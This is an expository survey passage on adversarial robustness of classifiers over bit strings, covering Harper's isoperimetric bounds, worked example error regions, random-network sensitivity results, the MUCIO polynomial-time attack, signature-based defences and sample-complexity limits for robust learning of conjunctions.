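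Harper returned to the vertex problem for larger alphabets in 1999. According to Barber and Erde's *Isoperimetry in integer lattices* (2017), he replaced it with a continuous problem and solved that exactly, which gives an approximate answer to the original. The best sets of different sizes are not nested, so no single ordering of the strings has optimal initial segments of every size, as the simplicial order does on the hypercube. Barber and Erde say that such a lack of nesting seems to rule out a proof by compression.

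Wang and colleagues infer an explicit bound from Harper's paper. Let x be the share of the alphabet in the first group, and treat it as any number between 0 and 1, even if no actual group has that share. A set made of all strings with at most r symbols from the second group then holds a fraction

Σ C(n, i) x^(n−i) (1 − x)^i, for i from 0 to r

of all strings, and t changes add the terms from r + 1 to r + t. To bound the expansion of an arbitrary set, we find all pairs of x and r that give its size and take the pair for which the added terms are smallest.

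For large n, the gain is smallest at x = 1/2, the binary case. At 1% error, 1.16√n changes are therefore enough to reach an error from half of the inputs, for uniform symbols from any alphabet. Alphabets with an even number of symbols attain this limit. With three symbols, the worst case for n = 10,000 is between about 110 and 116 changes.

The bound also improves the constant for biased bits. A bit that equals 1 with probability 0.3 can be replaced by a uniform symbol from a ten-letter alphabet in which three letters stand for 1. This replacement doesn't change the probability of the error region or the distance to it, so 1.16√n holds for all independent positions when n is large. McDiarmid's constant is larger, but its proof is short and valid for every n. For rare features, Freedman's bound is still much better than either.

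Two related problems have exact solutions. If we count edges instead of neighbouring strings, the first strings in dictionary order are optimal for larger alphabets as well as for bits. Ahlswede and Cai (1997) describe this result in *General Edge-isoperimetric Inequalities, Part II*. In the other problem, the symbols are ordered levels, such as brightness, and a change from level 2 to level 5 counts as three steps. A theorem of Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader gives the slowest-growing sets of every size for this problem, and these sets fit inside one another. Barber and Erde describe the theorem as a generalisation of Harper's.

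## Comparing the bound with particular error regions

Two classifiers with the same error rate can differ greatly in how many bit flips it takes to cause a mistake. The table compares five error regions for strings of 10,000 bits. The last column gives the average distance to a Hamming ball of the same size, which is the largest average that Harper's theorem allows.

| Error region | Error rate | Average flips to a mistake | Average for a ball of that size |
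|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with at most 4,883 ones | 1.0% | 117 | 117 |
| Strings with exactly 5,000 ones | 0.8% | 40 | 121 |
| Strings that begin with seven zeros | 0.8% | 3.5 | 121 |
| A random 1% of all strings | 1.0% | 0.99 | 117 |
| Strings on which two parity rules disagree | 50% | 0.5 | 20 |

### Threshold rules

Suppose that 10,000 sensors each send a 1 when they are working, and an alarm should sound when 4,883 or fewer do. A classifier that never sounds the alarm is wrong exactly on the strings with at most 4,883 ones, which form a full Hamming ball around the all-zeros string. A string outside this ball gets closer only by turning ones into zeros, one layer per flip. The adversarial risk therefore equals the lower bound at every budget. It is 1.0% with no flips, 50.4% with 117 flips and 99.1% with 234.

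This classifier misses a rare class altogether, but a slightly wrong threshold produces a different error region. If the correct label is 1 for strings with at least 5,000 ones, but the classifier requires 5,001, the two rules disagree only on strings with exactly 5,000 ones. That layer makes up 0.8% of the cube and lies in the middle, where most strings are, so an adversary can reach it from both sides. The average distance to the layer is 40 flips, which is a third of the average distance to a ball of the same size but still grows in proportion to √n.

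### Subcubes and conjunctions

The strings that begin with seven zeros form a subcube. To reach it, an adversary only has to flip the 1s among the first seven bits, 3.5 on average. A decision tree, which classifies an input by testing one bit at a time, has this error region if its only mistake is a wrong label at the end of a path of seven tests. One flip raises its risk to 6.3%, two to 22.7% and three to 50%, and seven flips are always enough. Adding irrelevant bits to the input raises Harper's limit but leaves the classifier just as vulnerable.

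A subcube that fixes k bits has probability 2^(−k) and is k/2 flips away from a random point on average, so halving the error rate adds only half a flip. At an error rate of about one in a million, k is 20 and the average distance is 10 flips, while a ball with the same probability in 10,000 dimensions would be 238 flips away on average.

The 20-variable conjunction that FIND-S failed to learn from 100-bit strings is almost exactly this case, because its error region is a subcube that fixes 20 bits, minus the all-ones string. The bound that holds for every n gives √(100·ln(2^20)/2), or 26 flips, and summing the layers exactly gives 24. Diochnos and colleagues measured an average of about 10. With 10 flips, an adversary can move 59% of inputs into the error region, though the theorem guarantees only about 0.35%.

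### Scattered mistakes

Suppose each string independently has a 1% chance of being in the error region. With 1,000 bits, an input and its neighbours make up 1,001 strings. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^1001, so at most one flip is needed to reach an error from all but about 4 in 100,000 inputs. There are 500,501 strings within two flips of an input, and the chance that any input has no error among them is below 10^(−1,800). The bound for a 1% error rate allows half of the inputs to be about 37 flips from an error.

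Longer inputs make this classifier more vulnerable, because every extra bit gives each string another neighbour. With 20 bits, only 19% of inputs are one flip away from a mistake.

Parity rules are vulnerable for a different reason. Let the ground truth be the parity of one set of positions and the classifier the parity of a different set. Flipping a position that belongs to only one of the sets changes only one rule's output, so it switches the rules between agreement and disagreement. The two rules therefore disagree on exactly half of the cube, and every input is within one flip of a mistake. This is true even if the classifier uses 4,999 of the 5,000 correct positions. However, such a high error rate makes the fault easy to detect.

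### What a classifier near the limit must look like

Suppose an error region has the size of a full ball. If its adversarial risk equals the lower bound at any budget of at least one flip, and that risk is below 100%, then the region is a ball. Any excess over the bound after the first flip would persist, because a larger set also has a larger minimum expansion. The first expansion must therefore be minimal, and as Räty notes, only a ball has that property at these sizes. By Keevash and Long's stability theorem, a region of such a size whose first expansion is very slightly above the minimum must be very nearly a ball. Whether a classifier this close to the bound misclassifies an input depends almost entirely on how many bits separate the input from one particular string. There is no obvious reason why training would produce this pattern, so the bound is probably a poor estimate of most classifiers'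 robustness.

However, "close to the limit" has to be taken strictly, because a region can be far from ball-shaped and still require a number of flips proportional to √n. Suppose a classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones among the first 5,000 of their 10,000 bits. The average distance to this error region is 82 flips, or 71% of the limit, yet the region shares less than a third of its strings with any ball of the same size.

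### Random deep networks on bit strings

These regions come from rules chosen to illustrate a point. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies networks with random weights to find out how a typical neural network behaves. Each network maps a string of n bits to a number, whose sign is the label. The weights are independent draws from normal distributions, and the hidden layers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0. There is no ground truth, so the results are about changes in prediction, not errors.

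For very wide networks, they proved that the nearest string with a different label is on average at least about

√(n/(2π ln n))

flips away, which is 13 flips for 10,000 bits. A function chosen uniformly from all possible labellings of the cube needs only one flip, because about half of the n neighbours of any string have the other label.

The paper gives a heuristic argument for the √(n/ln n) scale. Flipping one input bit changes the output by a random amount whose typical size is at most 2/√n standard deviations of the output. The best of the n flips changes it by about √(2 ln n) times as much. An adversary who always takes the best flip therefore needs about √(n/(8 ln n)) ≈ 0.354√(n/ln n) flips to bring a typical output to 0.

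The proof replaces this constant with 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. For an input whose output is z standard deviations from 0, it counts the strings at distance a√(n/ln n) that have the other label. As a increases, there are more strings at that distance, and each is more likely to have the other label. For networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer), the expected count tends to 0 as n grows if a is below z/2, and to infinity if a is above it. The nearest string with the other label is therefore at a distance of about (z/2)√(n/ln n). The average of z over random networks is √(2/π), so the average of z/2 is 1/√(2π).

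The argument supports the lower bound more firmly, because an expected count near 0 means that such strings rarely exist. A large expected count might come from a few unusual networks, so the claim that the distance is close to this value relies more on the simulations.

Harper's theorem implies that if a function assigns each label to half of the cube, the average distance to the other label is at most about √(n/(2π)), or 40 flips for 10,000 bits. The majority rule reaches this limit. The formula for random networks gives a distance smaller by a factor of √(ln n), which is about 3 for 10,000 bits. This comparison is rough because a random network may assign one label to more than half of the cube, which raises the limit.

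Suppose h and c agree on x but disagree on x'. Then at least one of them changed its output between the two strings, so a correctly classified input is at least as far from a mistake as it is from the nearest change in either h or c. If both functions are stable, mistakes are far from most correctly classified inputs. If the ground truth is a parity rule, the network's stability gives no such guarantee, because every single bit flip changes c. De Palma and colleagues show that a random network computes parity with probability exponentially small in n, even though parity has a very short description. The bias they found is therefore towards functions that tolerate many flips, not towards short descriptions as such.

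### Chosen flips and random flips

The same networks tolerate far more flips when the flips are random. De Palma and colleagues proved that if an input's bits are flipped one at a time in random order, without repeats, the average number of flips needed to change the label grows at least in proportion to n. Random changes to the output partly cancel, so after h flips the output has typically moved by about 2√(h/n) standard deviations, which reaches 1 at h = n/4. For a uniformly random function, the average is two flips, because each new string has an even chance of having the other label.

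The simulations tested 1,000 random networks for each input length, each on one random string. The networks had two hidden layers of n neurons each. To find the nearest change, a greedy search repeatedly flipped whichever bit moved the output furthest towards 0. The fitted constant was 0.405, within 1.5% of the predicted 0.399. Flipping bits at random took about 0.33n flips. For 10,000 bits, the formulas give 13 chosen flips and about 3,300 random ones.

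A greedy search can miss a smaller set of flips that changes the label, so the experimenters also searched exhaustively on strings of 50, 100 and 150 bits. The two methods gave similar distributions, differing by less than four percentage points at each distance. At 100 bits, the exhaustive search changed the label with a single flip for 38% of inputs, so a √(n/ln n) average gives little protection at short lengths.

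The error regions in the table also respond differently to random flips. If 1% of strings are wrong at random, a correctly classified input takes about 100 random flips to reach a mistake but usually only one chosen flip. Random flips mostly miss the subcube. Suppose we flip each bit of an input once, in random order. The input passes through the subcube only if every 1 among its first seven bits flips before any of the zeros there. This happens for one input in 16, counting those that start in the subcube, for any n. A tester who tries random flips could easily conclude that this classifier is very robust, although at most seven chosen flips always defeat it.

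Depth can remove the protection against random flips. In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) analysed random networks that take bit strings as input and whose neurons each output only the sign of their input. With a fixed number of layers, flipping a tiny share of the bits at random is unlikely to change the label. If the number of layers grows with n, however slowly, the labels before and after the flips become almost uncorrelated. De Palma and colleagues similarly warn that with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the constant in their distance formula can shrink exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

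### Networks after training

These results are for networks with random weights, as they are before training, and might not hold for trained networks. For example, if a network is trained to output the last bit of its input, one flip is always enough to change the output. De Palma and colleagues tested a more ordinary task by training 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, with each image reduced to 784 black-or-white pixels. The average accuracy on test images was 98.8%. On random strings, the average distance to a change in label was close to the 4.33 flips predicted for untrained networks.

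The distances were different for real test images, where changing the prediction took 10.47 flips on average for correctly classified images and 2.30 for misclassified ones. With two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it correct, provided the flips don't alter the digit's true class, so 2.30 is the average distance to a correct prediction. The 10.47 average can't be compared directly with Harper's limit, because digit images are far from uniformly random, but it suggests that training moves the boundary away from the data while leaving the rest of the cube mostly unchanged.

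De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd later extended their theory to images with continuous pixel values and to most common network designs in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They proved that the total change in pixel values needed to alter the label is at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the upper limit that concentration of measure places on classifiers with a constant error rate. An image moved in a direction fixed in advance can travel a distance comparable to its own Euclidean length without changing label, which is about √n times the length of the best-chosen change.

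In their tests on trained networks, training hardly changed the distance for real MNIST images but reduced it for random ones. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, training reduced the distance by a factor of roughly three. The CIFAR10 networks were also 16.3 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, and De Palma and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on noise-like signals. The distance kept the same order of magnitude after training in both cases, but a factor of three matters to anyone who wants to use the formula as a guarantee.

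For transformers, the design behind current language models, the evidence is mostly about single flips. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* reports that random transformers are less sensitive to single flips than random recurrent networks, which are less sensitive than random functions. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has some strings whose label no single flip can change. This excludes parity and the rule that copies the first bit, because under both, every string has a neighbour with the other label. The majority rule remains possible, and their transformers learned it reliably.

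The theorem guarantees only polynomially many such strings in n, which is a negligible share of all 2^n. It is therefore much less informative about a typical input than the average distances for ReLU networks are. In the experiments, though, most strings had low sensitivity before training, and this bias persisted afterward.

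## Finding the bit flips in polynomial time

An adversary who knows that a 10,000-bit input lies within 117 flips of a mistake still has about 10^275 ways to choose 117 positions. Random guessing doesn't help. If the classifier errs on strings with at most 4,883 ones and the input has 5,000, then flipping 117 random bits reaches a mistake only if all of them are 1s, which has a probability of about 3 in 10^36. Flipping 1,000 random bits works about once in 20,000 tries, and flipping 5,000 works 1% of the time, which is no better than drawing a new random string.

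Anyone who knows the shape of this error region can reach it easily, since changing any 117 ones to zeros is enough. It is harder to determine whether one efficient method works for every error region. If none does, a classifier could have mistakes near almost every input and still be safe in practice, just as an encrypted message is safe even though trying every key would eventually reveal it.

### The search problem

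Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied algorithms that receive a random input x, can draw more inputs from the same distribution, and can test whether any string lies in the error region E by comparing h and c on it. The algorithm must return a member of E close to x in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. When such an algorithm exists for every sufficiently large E, the distribution has computational concentration of measure. The task resembles nearest-neighbour search, which looks through a stored collection for an item close to a query, except that E is far too large to store and only the typical distance matters.

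Mahloujifar and Mahmoody solved the problem for product distributions and fairly large error regions. Let pᵢ be the probability that the string ends up in E if we keep its first i symbols, including any changes made so far, and redraw the rest at random. Then p₀ = μ, and pₙ is 0 or 1. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order and replaces a symbol if the best alternative would raise p by at least a fixed amount τ, or if the existing symbol would lower p by at least τ.

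The symbols it keeps move p up and down in small steps, whose total is typically around τ√n. This total must stay well below μ, or p could fall to 0, so τ has to be much smaller than μ/√n. Each replacement gains about τ and p can't exceed 1, so the number of replacements is at most about 1/τ, which is some multiple of √n/μ. To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the exact bound on the average number of changes is

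(2/μ)·√(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

For a constant error rate, this bound has the right order, √n, but its constant is large. Raising the error rate from 1% to 99% takes up to 460√n changes, which is more than n until n reaches about 212,000. With an initial error rate of 10% and 10,000 bits, the bound is about 4,600, only slightly below the 5,000 flips it takes on average to turn a random input into one fixed string in E. If μ is below about 1/√n, the bound is useless for every n.

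### MUCIO

Etesami and colleagues removed this restriction by measuring changes in p as ratios. If p is 1%, a symbol that reduces it to 0 changes it by only 0.01, which the additive rule may ignore, but after that no continuation can reach E. Their algorithm, MUCIO (for "multiplicative conditional influence optimizer"), uses a parameter λ > 0 and does the following at each position i:

1. Find the symbol that makes pᵢ largest. If this value is at least e^λ·pᵢ₋₁, put that symbol in position i, whatever was there before.
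2. Otherwise, if the existing symbol would make pᵢ at most e^(−λ)·pᵢ₋₁, replace it with the best symbol.
3. Otherwise, keep the existing symbol.

Since pᵢ₋₁ is the average of pᵢ over a random choice of symbol, the best symbol never lowers p. A symbol that the algorithm keeps lowers p by a factor of less than e^λ. So p never reaches 0. Since pₙ must be 0 or 1, it is 1, which means the final string always lies in E.

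For example, suppose a classifier of seven-bit strings errs on the 29 of 128 strings (22.7%) that have at most two ones. With λ = 0.65, the algorithm forces a bit that multiplies p by at least 1.92 and rejects one that multiplies it by 0.52 or less. On the input 1101011, it proceeds as follows.

| Position | Bit | p before | p with a 0 here | p with a 1 here | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.7% | 34.4% | 10.9% | change to 0 (rule 2) |
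| 2 | 1 | 34.4% | 50% | 18.8% | keep |
| 3 | 0 | 18.8% | 31.3% | 6.3% | keep |
| 4 | 1 | 31.3% | 50% | 12.5% | change to 0 (rule 2) |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 25% | keep |
| 6 | 1 | 75% | 100% | 50% | keep |
| 7 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | change to 0 (rule 1) |

The result is 0100010. Three flips are the fewest possible, because the input has five ones and strings in the error region have at most two. The algorithm doesn't always make the fewest flips, since it decides on each bit without looking at the later bits. For instance, it changes the first bit of 1000000, although that string is already in the error region. Over all 128 inputs, it makes 1.80 flips on average, while the average distance to the error region is 1.57.

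### Why about √n replacements are enough

The proof follows the logarithm of p, which rises from ln μ to 0, a total of ln(1/μ).

Take a position where rule 1 doesn't apply, and let R be the factor by which the existing symbol would multiply p, or e^(−λ) if the factor is smaller than that. R lies between e^(−λ) and e^λ and its average is at least 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of ln R is then at least −λ²/2. When the algorithm uses rule 2, ln p doesn't fall, whereas ln R would have been −λ, so the replacement gains at least λ. Under rule 1, ln p rises by at least λ directly. If K is the number of replacements, adding up all n positions gives

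ln(1/μ) ≥ λ·(average of K) − nλ²/2

and therefore

average of K ≤ ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2

If λ is too small, the algorithm makes many replacements for little gain. If it is too large, the symbols it keeps pull p down too far, and it needs more replacements to make up for this. The best choice is λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), which gives an average of at most

√(2n ln(1/μ))

This is exactly twice McDiarmid's bound on the average distance. With 10,000 bits and 1% error, it is 303 changes. K also counts positions where rule 1 picks the symbol that was already there, so there are fewer actual flips.

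Etesami and colleagues also show that the number of replacements K is at least k with probability at most e^(nλ² − kλ)/μ. Setting λ = k/(2n) shows that all but a fraction δ of inputs need at most 2√(n ln(1/(μδ))) replacements. In the same example, 99% of inputs need at most 607 replacements. The paper's final parameters give a larger budget of 842 because they multiply two logarithms that this bound adds.

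### Estimating the probabilities

The algorithm can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates p by keeping the current prefix, redrawing the remaining symbols many times, and counting how often the result lies in E. Only a fraction p of the samples land in E, so estimating a ratio reliably takes many samples when p is small. MUCIO therefore gives up if p falls far below μ. This rarely happens, because ln p falls by at most λ²/2 per position on average and never by more than λ at once. With these changes, the running time is polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ, and the distance is of order √(n ln(1/(μδ))), the same order as in the existence bound.

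Polynomial time can still be very long. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's proven running time for the earlier algorithm grows as n^12, and for 10,000 bits that factor alone is 10^48. They did not try to minimise the running time in their proof, and a rough calculation for MUCIO gives a much smaller number. Estimating a probability of 1% to within about a hundredth of its value takes around a million samples. Doing this for both values of each of 10,000 bits takes about 2 × 10^10 membership tests for one input.

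An adversary who can only run membership tests cannot avoid some dependence on 1/μ. If a classifier errs on one in a billion strings, scattered at random, the adversary needs about a billion tests to find a mistake. Harper's theorem still guarantees that half of all 10,000-bit inputs are within about 300 flips of a misclassified string.

### Why nearby queries are not enough

When MUCIO processes the first bit of a 10,000-bit input, it redraws the other 9,999, so it tests strings about 5,000 flips away to find one within a few hundred. Etesami and colleagues proved that any efficient algorithm for arbitrary error regions must do something similar.

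Their proof codes the bits as +1 and −1 and picks a hidden random sign aᵢ for each position. The error region consists of the strings for which the sum of aᵢxᵢ is at most 0, about half of the cube. For a million bits, a typical string outside the region might have a sum of 1,000. Each flip changes the sum by 2, up or down depending on the hidden sign, so this string is 500 flips from the region. If an algorithm flips 1,000 bits without knowing the signs, it reaches the region only if at least 750 of the flips lower the sum, which has probability below 10^(−54). For an input one standard deviation outside the region, a blind query that flips d bits succeeds with probability at most about e^(−n/(8d)), so the number of queries needed grows exponentially in n/d.

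Etesami and colleagues rule out non-adaptive algorithms, which fix all their queries before seeing any answers. They show that no list of polynomially many strings, all within n^(1−c) flips of the input for some fixed c > 0, can achieve any fixed success rate above one half for every region containing half of all inputs. Leaving the input unchanged already succeeds on the half that start in the region.

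Choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help an algorithm that only tests strings within its flip budget. The algorithm can stop once it finds a string in the error region, and every answer before that is "no", so it could have chosen all its queries in advance by assuming that answer each time. Queries far from the input are more useful because they can land near the boundary of the region, where changing one bit often changes the answer, which gives information about that bit's hidden sign.

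The number of tries needed grows exponentially, but it is still manageable at moderate lengths. With 10,000 bits and an input 50 flips from such a region, flipping 300 random bits works about 0.35% of the time, so a few hundred tries are usually enough. The bound also assumes that the adversary learns only whether a string is a mistake. It doesn't apply to the greedy search that De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd ran on random networks, because that search compared the network's numerical outputs.

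### What the adversary needs

The membership test requires the correct label of every string it examines, including random strings that experts may be unable to label. An adversary with access only to the classifier can still run the algorithm by targeting the set of strings to which the classifier assigns a particular output. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that this gives an efficient prediction-change attack.

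The adversary also needs a way to redraw the rest of the string. Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to strings whose symbols depend on earlier ones, provided that the adversary can continue the process from any prefix. In this version, however, changing a symbol affects the symbols drawn after it. Suppose a source produces either n zeros or n ones, with equal probability, and only the string of ones is a mistake. An adversary who intervenes while the source is running needs only to set the first bit to 1, because the other bits copy it, but one who receives the finished string of zeros has to flip all n bits. The extended theorem suits its original setting, protocols in which several parties send messages in turn to produce a random bit and an adversary alters some of the messages. For a finished input, it bounds the number of flips only if the positions are independent.

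Changes can also have different weights at different positions, and the weight at one position may depend on the symbols before it but not on the whole input. Talagrand's inequality allows weights that depend on the whole input, and Etesami and colleagues leave open whether it has an efficient version.

### Protection from computational hardness

MUCIO shows that a classifier can't rely on the adversary's limited computing power when the positions are independent and the error rate isn't extremely small. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to show that it sometimes can when the positions are dependent. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute efficiently, but that anyone can check with the matching public key.

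In the first construction, each input consists of a message x, a short signature of x, and an error-correcting encoding of the public key. The classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier labels x as usual, and if not, it reports tampering, which counts as a failed attack. An adversary who changes x needs a new signature and can't compute one in polynomial time. The adversary could instead substitute a public key whose secret half it knows, but because of the encoding, this takes a number of flips proportional to n. With unlimited time, an adversary could find a valid signature by trying every possibility, and replacing the old one takes few flips because signatures are short. Under this flip budget, an efficient adversary can barely raise the risk above the ordinary error rate, while an unlimited one can do as much damage as it could without the signatures.

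A second construction works for classifiers that must always output a label. Inputs with label 1 carry n copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry n copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if it finds a valid copy. Within the budget, an efficient adversary can neither corrupt all n valid copies nor forge a valid signature. An adversary with unlimited computation can write one valid signature into any input with label 0 and make the classifier output 1, which raises the risk from 0 to 50%.

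Neither example conflicts with the result for independent positions, because a signature depends on the message. If an adversary could change x before the source signed it, the signature would be valid for the altered message.

The protection depends on the flip budget, which may not bind a real attacker. Each input comes with its own key, so without that budget anyone could create a new key and sign a message with it. Garg and colleagues also use the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, the second construction would need a correct label for a string with one valid signature and n − 1 invalid ones. Its source never produces such a string.

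Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Given a classifier, an input and a budget, one can write a Boolean formula whose solutions are exactly the successful adversarial examples. Suppose that efficient adversaries do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on data that can be generated efficiently. Then one can also efficiently generate formulas that almost always have solutions, but for which no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability. An unconditional proof that a classifier is protected in this way against efficient adversaries would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Whether natural tasks such as image classification offer any such protection remains open.

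*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that if one side, attacker or defender, has quadratically more computing power than the other, every classification task that the weaker side can learn has either an attack that works against all weaker defenders or a defence that works against all weaker attackers. The guarantees are modest. For one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of inputs on average, while the defence either keeps errors below 54% or flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.1 percentage points. The attacker may send any inputs that the defender can't reliably tell from natural ones, so the theorem doesn't bound the number of bit flips.

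## Learning a classifier that stays correct under bit flips

A classifier that agrees with the ground truth on every string has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. But a learner trained on a limited number of labelled examples usually outputs a rule with a small error, which an adversary may be able to exploit. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random inputs, a learner with a polynomial number of examples can withstand about log n flips but no more, which is far below √n.

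### What a robust learner has to do

In Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an unknown ground truth c from a known class labels a sample of independent random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learner must output a classifier h whose risk is at most ε. Gourdeau and colleagues keep this model but replace the ordinary risk with the error-region adversarial risk at flip budget r. A class is efficiently r-robustly learnable if a learner can meet this requirement for every c in the class with a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition doesn't limit computing time, so learning fails only when the examples contain too little information.

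The budget may grow with n. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* defines the robustness threshold of a class as a budget that allows efficient robust learning, while any faster-growing budget makes it impossible.

The impossibility proofs share one step. Suppose an adversary can turn x into a string on which two candidate rules, c₁ and c₂, disagree. Whatever the classifier h outputs on that string, it is wrong under at least one of the rules. So the adversarial risk of h when c₁ is the truth plus its adversarial risk when c₂ is the truth is at least the share of inputs from which the adversary can reach a disagreement. If the training sample fits both rules equally well, the learner cannot tell which is true, and its adversarial risk under at least one of them is at least half that share.

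### One flip and two bits that always agree

A dictator is a rule that copies a single bit. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and suppose the source only produces strings in which these two bits are equal. The two rules then agree on every example, so no sample can distinguish them, however large. Either rule has zero ordinary risk, so the problem is trivial for a PAC learner. But flipping the first bit of any of these strings makes c₁ and c₂ disagree, so for at least one of the two targets, the learned rule has an adversarial risk of at least 50% with a budget of one flip.

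Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to every nontrivial class. A class is trivial if it contains only one function, or only two that differ on every string. In the general proof, the source can produce every string, but the bits that matter almost always match a fixed pattern. Strings that break the pattern are so rare that a sample of polynomial size will probably contain none.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* concedes that it may be unfair to demand the right answer on such strings. If a dataset records the same feature twice, for example, an input in which the two copies differ doesn't describe anything real. The paper also notes that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro obtained guarantees for all distributions in 2019 under the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the label of the original input. The impossibility comes from requiring correct labels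 on inputs for which the source gives no examples.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

To rule out duplicated bits, Gourdeau and colleagues assume that similar strings have similar probabilities. A distribution is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit never changes a string's probability by more than a factor of α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. A distribution over independent bits is α-log-Lipschitz if each bit equals 1 with a probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α). The bits can be somewhat dependent, as height and weight are, but every string must have positive probability.

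The proofs use the consequence that, even when all the other bits are known, the remaining bit takes each of its two values with probability at least η = 1/(1 + α). For fair coins, η is 1/2. If a word occurs in 1% of messages, η is at most 1/100. The sample sizes below contain high powers of 1/η, so the theory is of little use for inputs with many rare features.

### Two conjunctions that look alike

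Suppose the inputs are uniform strings of 10,000 bits, and an adversary can flip up to 20 of them. Let c₁ and c₂ be monotone conjunctions of 40 variables each that share no variables. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 2^(−40). The chance that any of a million examples satisfies either conjunction is about 2 in a million, so the learner almost certainly sees only the label 0.

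A typical input, however, has about 20 ones among the 40 variables of each rule. In 81% of inputs, the adversary can make one of the two rules true with at most 20 flips while the other stays false. Any classifier h therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 40%, averaged over the two targets, even though the classifier that always outputs 0 has an ordinary risk of about one in a trillion.

The same construction works for any budget r up to n/4, with conjunctions of 2r variables. With fewer than about 0.35 · 4^r examples, at least half of all samples contain only examples that both targets label 0. Every learner therefore has an average adversarial risk above 10% on one of the two targets.

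| Flip budget | Number of examples that is still too small |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 350 |
| 10 | 360,000 |
| 13 | 23 million |
| 20 | 4 × 10^11 |
| 117 | 10^70 |

If r grows faster than log n, then 4^r grows faster than any polynomial, which is the 2019 impossibility result. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) made the dependence on the budget r explicit in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*. They showed that for any constant κ below 2 and large enough n, the learner needs more than 2^(κr) examples. Ordinary PAC learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to n, so robustness requires more examples than ordinary learning once r exceeds about ½ log₂ n, or seven flips for 10,000 bits. The bound also applies to every class that includes the monotone conjunctions, such as decision lists and halfspaces (rules that compare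 a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold).

### Why log n flips are manageable

The standard algorithm FIND-S is already robust to an adversary that can flip on the order of log n bits, if the sample is large enough. The proof treats short and long targets separately.

If the target has l variables, each example is positive and has a 0 at a given irrelevant variable with probability at least η^(l+1). FIND-S then deletes that variable, so

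m ≥ ln(n/δ)/η^(l+1)

examples are enough to delete all the irrelevant variables with probability 1 − δ. The learner then has the exact target, and no budget can hurt it. For 100 uniform bits and δ = 5%, the formula gives 3,892 examples for a target of 8 variables and 7,783 for one of 9. In the experiment by Diochnos and colleagues, 7,232 examples were indeed enough up to length 8.

FIND-S can have low adversarial risk on a long target without identifying it exactly. It never deletes a variable of the target c, so whenever its hypothesis h outputs 1, c does too. The two can disagree only on strings that satisfy c, and most random strings are too many flips away from all of these. If c has at least 42 variables and the bits are uniform, fewer than 1% of inputs can be made to satisfy c with a budget of 13 flips. The adversarial risk is therefore below 1%, whichever extra variables remain in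 h.

The sample therefore has to be large enough to identify every target of up to 41 variables. With 10,000 bits, for which log₂ n is about 13, and δ = 5%, this takes about 54 trillion examples. The table shows that 23 million are too few for this budget. The true requirement is between these numbers, and both are large for a budget that counts as easy. Gourdeau and colleagues' general proof uses looser estimates, under which the sample size for uniform bits grows as roughly the 22nd power of 1/ε. Polynomial growth in the sample size therefore doesn't guarantee that a defender can collect enough examples.

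Some classes avoid the problem because any rule in them with a small enough error is exactly correct. Two different parity rules disagree on at least a share η of inputs, so a learned parity rule with error below η must be the target. Majority rules over an unknown set of bits are also exactly learnable under the uniform distribution. Each bit in the set has a correlation of at least √(2/(πn)) with the label, which is 0.8% for 10,000 bits, and the other bits have none. A sample of order n log(n/δ) is enough to tell them apart. Both classes therefore tolerate any number of bit flips.

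### How log n and √n fit together

With 10,000 bits, the 1.17√n bound for a classifier with 1% error is 117 flips, while the log n threshold from the learning results is about 13. Harper's bound applies to any classifier with a fixed error rate. The log n threshold limits what a learner can guarantee from polynomially many examples, even when its error rate is far below 1%.

For a budget of 50 flips, Harper's theorem allows a classifier with 1% error to have an adversarial risk of only 9%. But a learner that has to work for all monotone conjunctions can't guarantee an average adversarial risk below 10% from fewer than 4 × 10^29 examples. The learner's mistakes are extremely rare, but they lie on a subcube, which expands much faster than a Hamming ball of the same size.

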